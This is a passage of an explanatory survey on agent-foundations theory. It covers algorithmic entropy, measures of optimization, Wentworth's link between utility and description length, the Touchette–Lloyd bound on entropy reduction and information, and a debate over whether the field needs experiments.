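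Ebtekar and Hutter base their case for the definition on physicists' use of entropy to calculate how much work, or useful energy, a system can provide. They argue that S(x) sets the limit for the particular state a system is in, while Shannon's formula gives only an average over a distribution. The two nearly always agree for an ordinary gas at equilibrium. In general, they agree if the distribution has a short description, most of its states have a surprisal close to the average, and the actual state is one of these typical ones.

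The paper gives an example of each condition failing. Suppose a robot flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. A calculation from the distribution predicts half a charge of work, but the robot will do either a full charge or none. The actual state can also be atypical because it has a pattern that the distribution misses, as when a memory holds the first million binary digits of π. If every string of a million bits is equally likely, the digits have a surprisal of a million bits, yet a short program can print them. A machine that compressed the memory could get more work out of it than the distribution allows, and would seem to break the second law of thermodynamics.

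In the remaining case, the distribution has no short description because it gives probability 1 to one complicated state. Its Shannon entropy is zero, which suggests that someone who knows the state could erase it without expending energy. Ebtekar and Hutter reply that the knowledge has to be stored somewhere, such as in a brain, and that the calculation should include this physical record.

S(x) also obeys a version of the second law. Ebtekar and Hutter use an earlier theorem of Levin's to show that the probability of S(x) falling by more than 1,000 bits plus a fixed constant is less than 2^(−1000). A thousand bits is about 10^(−20) joules per kelvin, far too little to notice in a gas.

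Scherlis could still call K(x) a surprisal, since it equals −log2 of the weight 2^(−K(x)). Ebtekar and Hutter make the same observation but add that the average of these surprisals has no physical meaning, because the individual values do not cluster around it. The useful number here is the one for a single state, which reverses the usage Scherlis defended. Soares's correction makes little difference here, since Ebtekar told a reader that the new definition equals cross-entropy up to a constant. The complication with endless sequences does not arise for a bounded system described to a fixed precision.

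The paper therefore gives good support to the idea that a single state can have an entropy, but not to Altair's broader claim that any way of singling out states with bits gives them an entropy. People can swap the labels of two states at will without changing how much work either state can do. Ebtekar and Hutter also have to assume that the chance of moving to each cell depends only on the present cell. The conditions under which real systems come close to this are an open problem.

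Nobody can compute K(x) in general, either. The length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x), but no method can prove that a particular x has a large K(x). If one could, a short program could use it to find and print such an x, so K(x) would be small. Ebtekar and Hutter think a useful entropy has to have this defect. If people could certify that a state had high entropy, a short program could find the state, make a second copy and use it to erase the original, which would lower the entropy. In practice, researchers can settle for an upper bound. Some have compressed the file that describes a single simulated configuration of a liquid, and found the compressed size a good guide to how far the liquid's entropy differs from that of an ideal gas.

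K(x) also depends on the choice of programming language. Ebtekar and Hutter estimate that even if translating between two languages took 12 gibibytes of code, the languages would agree on any system's entropy to within 10^(−12) joules per kelvin, which is negligible for a gas. But 12 gibibytes is about 100 billion bits, and a Rubik's Cube has only 65 bits of entropy. A translator of just a few hundred bits could change K(x) by more than that, so people still have to agree on the labels for the cube.

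## Whether a fall in entropy measures optimization and reveals what an agent knows

Altair defined entropy in order to measure optimization, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already linked the two. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed scoring an outcome by how rarely chance would do as well. He ranks all the possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that happened, and takes −log2 of that fraction. A one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9 bits. The same formula, −log2 P, gives the negentropy of a macrostate, and the macrostate in this case is "at least as good as what happened". Yudkowsky noticed the connection and described his score as negentropy relative to a preference ordering.

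Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) keeps the states and fixed rules of his December 2022 primer and adds a ranking of the states and a probability for each. The *absolute optimization* of a state is −log2 of the total probability of all states ranked at least as high. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins and wants as many heads as possible. Three heads scores 3 bits, two heads scores 1 bit (half of the eight states have two or more), one head scores 0.19 bits and no heads scores zero. *Relative optimization* is the difference in absolute optimization between two states, so going from one head to two adds 0.81 bits, and going from two to three adds 2 bits.

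The number of bits of optimization measured depends on what the observer expected. Altair imagines probes landing on a cloud-covered planet and rolling to the bottoms of its craters. Someone with a map of the craters would expect this, but someone who can see only the clouds would be surprised to find the probes clustered together, and so would attribute more bits to the craters.

The ranking does not have to be anyone's preference, so a ball rolling downhill counts as optimization, and agents are a special case. Dovetail's terminology page, *Optimization*, also distinguishes optimization from agents, but warns that researchers do not agree on what optimization is. It reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, whereas Yudkowsky's measure doesn't account for time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure also leaves out the number of attempts. Someone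 who generates a million random outcomes and keeps the best will typically score about 20 bits.

*My research agenda in agent foundations* leaves Altair's larger questions open. He wanted to know whether one can tell from a single state that optimization will follow, and whether a powerful optimizing system's effects can stay within a limited domain.

### What a fall in entropy leaves out

Yudkowsky's and Altair's measures require a ranking of states, whereas a fall in Shannon entropy can be calculated without one, and the results can differ. If a player knows exactly how a Rubik's Cube is scrambled, its entropy is zero both before and after they solve it, but the solved cube has 65.2 bits of absolute optimization. Turning ten shaken coins all heads up lowers their entropy by 10 bits, but turning them all tails up lowers it by the same amount, so the fall does not show which result the person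 wanted.

Adding a ranking creates a different problem, because an observer can choose one after the fact. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if the observer decides that someone wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that the description of the goal has to save more bits than it uses. Picking out one sequence from 2^30 takes 30 bits, so there is no net saving. "All heads" is much shorter, but even then "the coin always lands heads" may be a simpler explanation than a mind that wants heads. Altair acknowledged that his draft had the same weakness and said he had solved it in another.

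The laws of physics cause a further problem if they are reversible, meaning that no two states ever lead to the same next state. A set of a thousand possible states then always becomes a thousand different states, so it never shrinks. One of the primer's examples is a rule that seems to destroy a picture by scrambling its pixels but returns every pixel to its starting place after 150 steps. *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* discusses the mathematics of how thoroughly a rule mixes its states. Altair thinks this may matter because nobody can optimize a state that inevitably gets mixed up.

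Optimization must therefore lower the entropy of one part of the system and raise it elsewhere. Yudkowsky imagines a switch in an unknown position that determines whether the world survives. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, but that bit must move elsewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat. This is a good outcome for anyone who cares about the switch and not the photon. A fall in entropy can measure optimization only after someone has decided which part of the system matters.

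### Splitting a goal into two terms

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a way to account for the agent's goal. An agent that maximizes expected utility gives each outcome a value and acts to make the average value as high as possible. Wentworth uses these values to label the outcomes, giving better outcomes shorter labels, so that raising the average value means shortening the average label.

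Suppose a player values a heart at 2, a spade at 1, and a diamond or a club at 0. Labels of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits fit these values, since each length is 3 minus the value. They are also the best labels for the trick pack, whose distribution becomes the target, Q. If the player actually draws from a distribution P, the average label length is the cross-entropy, which splits into two terms:

H(P,Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

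D is the KL divergence. The player can shorten the average label by making the draw more predictable or by bringing its distribution closer to the target.

| Source of the card | Entropy H(P) | KL divergence D(P‖Q) | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pack | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Trick pack | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Hearts only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clubs only | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The best source, hearts only, has the same entropy as the worst, clubs only, but a different KL divergence. Matching the target exactly, as the trick pack does, is the best strategy only if the entropy is fixed. Wentworth thinks the fixed-entropy case is important because thermodynamics can prevent an agent from lowering the total entropy, so the agent can only reduce the KL divergence. He can also rewrite other problems so that the entropy is fixed. For example, if an agent chooses whether a coin or a die will decide something,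 he includes both results in the state, which makes the entropy the same whichever one the agent uses.

A commenter called localdeity objected that the number of bits may have little to do with what is at stake or how hard the task is. Someone who likes three quarters of all possible states needs to shrink the set by only 0.42 bits, however terrible the remaining quarter is. Wentworth replied that this is correct, because such a large target is easy to hit. Localdeity then described ten heavy rocks in a wall of 100 cubby-holes. Putting them all in the top row takes more work than putting them all in the bottom row, but both arrangements narrow the possibilities by 44 bits. Wentworth answered that the extra energy could have done something useful elsewhere, so the extra work shows up once the rest of the world is included. Localdeity was not persuaded, because the energy needed to turn one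 huge die could instead set a thousand small ones, a reduction of a thousand times as many bits.

Another commenter asked about goals that call for complexity, such as a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible. More holes can be arranged in more ways, so these walls need longer labels. Wentworth's solution was to give plain walls even longer labels. If the number of holes is unlimited, all the labels become infinitely long, but he subtracts the infinite part they share, as Altair does for continuous states. Wentworth's approach still connects goals to bits, but the bits measure cross-entropy, and a fall in entropy is only part of the score.

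### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A fall in entropy can still be evidence that an agent has information about its surroundings. Ear plugs reduce noise without any information about the sound outside, whereas noise-cancelling headphones detect the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it. In 2004, the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem that limits how much entropy can be reduced without such information.

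Let X be the starting state of the environment, A the action and Y the state that results. The *mutual information* I(X;A) is the number of bits that the action reveals about the starting state. A *blind policy* chooses actions without any information about X, so its mutual information is zero. If ΔH = H(X) − H(Y) is the fall in entropy, then

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A)

ΔH_blind is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Subtracting it from an observed fall gives the minimum information the policy must have used.

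To prove this, consider only the occasions when the agent takes one particular action, a. It then does what a blind policy that always takes a would do, so the entropy falls by at most ΔH_blind. The same limit holds for the average over all actions. The agent can exceed this limit overall only because its choice of action already separates the starting states into groups, which reduces their average entropy by I(X;A) bits.

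In a guessing game, a computer picks a random 5-bit string and a player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise the output is the computer's string. The computer's string has 5 bits of entropy, and the player wants the output to have as little as possible.

A blind player should always enter the same string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32, because the computer's strings 00000 and 11111 both lead to it, and each of the other 30 possible outputs has probability 1/32. The entropy is 4.94 bits. A player who sees some of the computer's bits can copy them and fill in the rest with 1s.

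| Bits seen | Final entropy | Fall in entropy | Minimum information implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column depends on ΔH_blind, which is 1 bit, not the 0.06 bits in the first row. A fixed guess merges only two starting strings, the guess itself and 00000, and merging two possibilities can remove at most 1 bit of entropy. It removes the full bit if the computer picks only between those two strings, with equal probability. The perfect player therefore needs at least 5 − 1 = 4 bits of information, and copying the whole string uses 5.

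The theorem doesn't show that the players who see one, two or three bits have any information, although they do. A different starting distribution can give a stronger bound. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four bits always guesses correctly and the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, which implies that the player has at least 3 bits of information. The bound is stronger still if a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. No blind policy can then lower the entropy from any starting distribution, so the same fall of 4 bits implies all 4 bits of information.

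The harsher game also shows why ΔH_blind has to cover every starting distribution. If the computer chooses between just two nonzero strings, a player who sees which one it chose uses 1 bit of information and lowers the entropy by 1 bit. A blind player guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits. The informed player therefore does about 3.5 bits better with only 1 bit of information.

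Information does not guarantee a fall in entropy, either. In the original game, a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite string never matches the computer, so the entropy stays at 5 bits. A model of the world presumably needs mutual information, but it must also involve much more.

### One observed bit and many bits of control

The theorem does not limit an agent to one bit of optimization per bit of observation, though it is easy to misread that way. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr_s, 2023) discusses a counterexample in which the first part of an action is checked against a secret key and, if it matches, the rest is copied into a target. An agent that knows a short key can therefore control a target of any length. Dr_s measures optimization by how much information the target contains about a goal, but the same result holds when it is measured by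 the fall in entropy.

Suppose the key is one random bit and the target is 1,000 random bits. An agent that sees the key can set the whole target to zeros, which lowers the entropy by 1,000 bits. An agent that can't see the key succeeds only half the time and lowers the entropy by 500 bits on average over the two keys, so seeing the one-bit key adds 500 bits to the average reduction.

This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd, because their baseline includes starting distributions in which the key is always 0. A blind agent that always enters 0 can then clear the whole target, so ΔH_blind is 1,000 bits. The theorem allows the informed agent a fall of up to 1,001 bits, so its actual fall of 1,000 bits does not imply that it had any information. Most of the agent's power to reduce entropy comes from the lock, which the theorem counts as part of the environment.

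Dr_s also asked what the lock would need in a reversible world. Overwriting the target with a message would destroy information, so the lock would have to swap the message with the target's old contents. Even the simplest version, which compares two bits and swaps two others if they match, uses up two "fuel" bits whose values are known in advance. The target becomes more orderly, but the entropy of the whole world stays the same.

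### From entropy to a goal

Wentworth's description length cannot directly replace entropy in the theorem. The average label length is a weighted average over pairs of starting states and actions, and one pair gives the largest improvement. A blind policy that always takes that action, starting from that state, does at least as well as any informed policy. Since no policy can beat this baseline, the inequality never implies that an agent has information.

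*Do-Divergence* uses a different baseline. It compares Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules by watching them, with a demon that takes each action just as often but without looking. The KL divergence between the two demons' results is at most the mutual information between the original demon's actions and its observations.

A member of Dovetail's 2026 research fellowship used a similar comparison to bring in a goal, with substantial help on the proofs from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The goal is a distribution over results, and a policy's loss, L, is the average KL divergence between the goal and what the policy achieves. If L_blind is the lowest loss any blind policy can reach, the result has the form

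I(X;A) ≥ L_blind − L − C√L

where C is a constant for the problem. The correction term C√L vanishes when the policy meets the goal exactly. The fellow also says that some such correction is unavoidable and is not just a product of a loose proof, but states the theorem behind this claim without proving it.

The fellow's example is an agent that must go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. Rain and dry weather each have probability ½. The agent can also stay at home, which counts as failure. The goal is certain success. The blind policy that lowers entropy most is to stay at home, because failure is then certain and entropy falls from 1 bit, the uncertainty about the weather, to zero. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time lowers entropy by only 0.92 bits. This is less than the blind policy's 1 bit, so the Touchette–Lloyd theorem implies nothing about the agent's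 information.

Under the new measure, staying at home has an infinite loss. The best blind policy is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds has zero loss, so it must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. For the agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the loss is about 0.014 bits, and the minimum information required is still above zero after the correction. The goal can also include variety, as in poker, where a player who always responds to a given hand the same way is easy to exploit. The new baseline is also easier to calculate. If every desired result is achievable, a step-by-step procedure converges on L_blind, whereas finding ΔH_blind can mean searching through every starting distribution.

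All of these results concern information about the current state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask instead what a policy reveals about the environment's rules. They consider an environment with n states and m actions in each, whose transition probabilities are completely unknown. There are m^n policies that pick one action for each state. For any reward that is not the same in every state, each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments, because relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore gives exactly n log2 m bits about the rules. With three states and two actions, that is 3 bits.

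This covers rewards collected over many steps, whereas Harwood and colleagues call the Touchette–Lloyd setting simplified because it covers only a fall in entropy over a single step. But the 3 bits come from knowing that the policy is optimal. A policy chosen at random has a one-in-eight chance of being optimal, and if it is, it reveals just as much about the rules even though the agent has learned nothing. The paper makes no claim about how an agent stores its information.

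### Whether the results reach real systems

Altair says he does not test his ideas with experiments. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), he describes the field as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon mathematically. The powerful agents he worries about do not exist yet, building one as an experiment would be too dangerous, and he does not think present AI models show the behaviour he wants to explain. He believes researchers already have the facts they need and only need to understand them. He follows the example of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation by thinking about what computing is rather than by running experiments.

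A commenter rejects this in a long reply to the post, arguing that only experiments can show whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real, and that famous successes such as Turing's are misleading because people forget the elegant theories that led nowhere. Humans and existing AI models are both partly agent-like, so a theory of agents should explain something about them. If it doesn't, the commenter sees little reason to trust it on the first dangerous systems, which may be no closer to ideal agents. Another reader points out that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thought experiments have produced a large share of the most important ideas in science. The commenter answers that those ideas became reliable only after scientists had tested them.

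The theorems about entropy and information are proved, but an experiment could show whether they are informative outside small games. Even in the guessing game, which has 32 starting states and known rules, the theorem does not detect the information that three of the five sighted players have. To apply the theorem to an existing AI model, researchers would have to define the model's environment, choose which parts of it matter and work out what a blind policy could achieve. They could try this in a simulated environment whose rules they know, without waiting for the dangerous agents that Altair has in mind.
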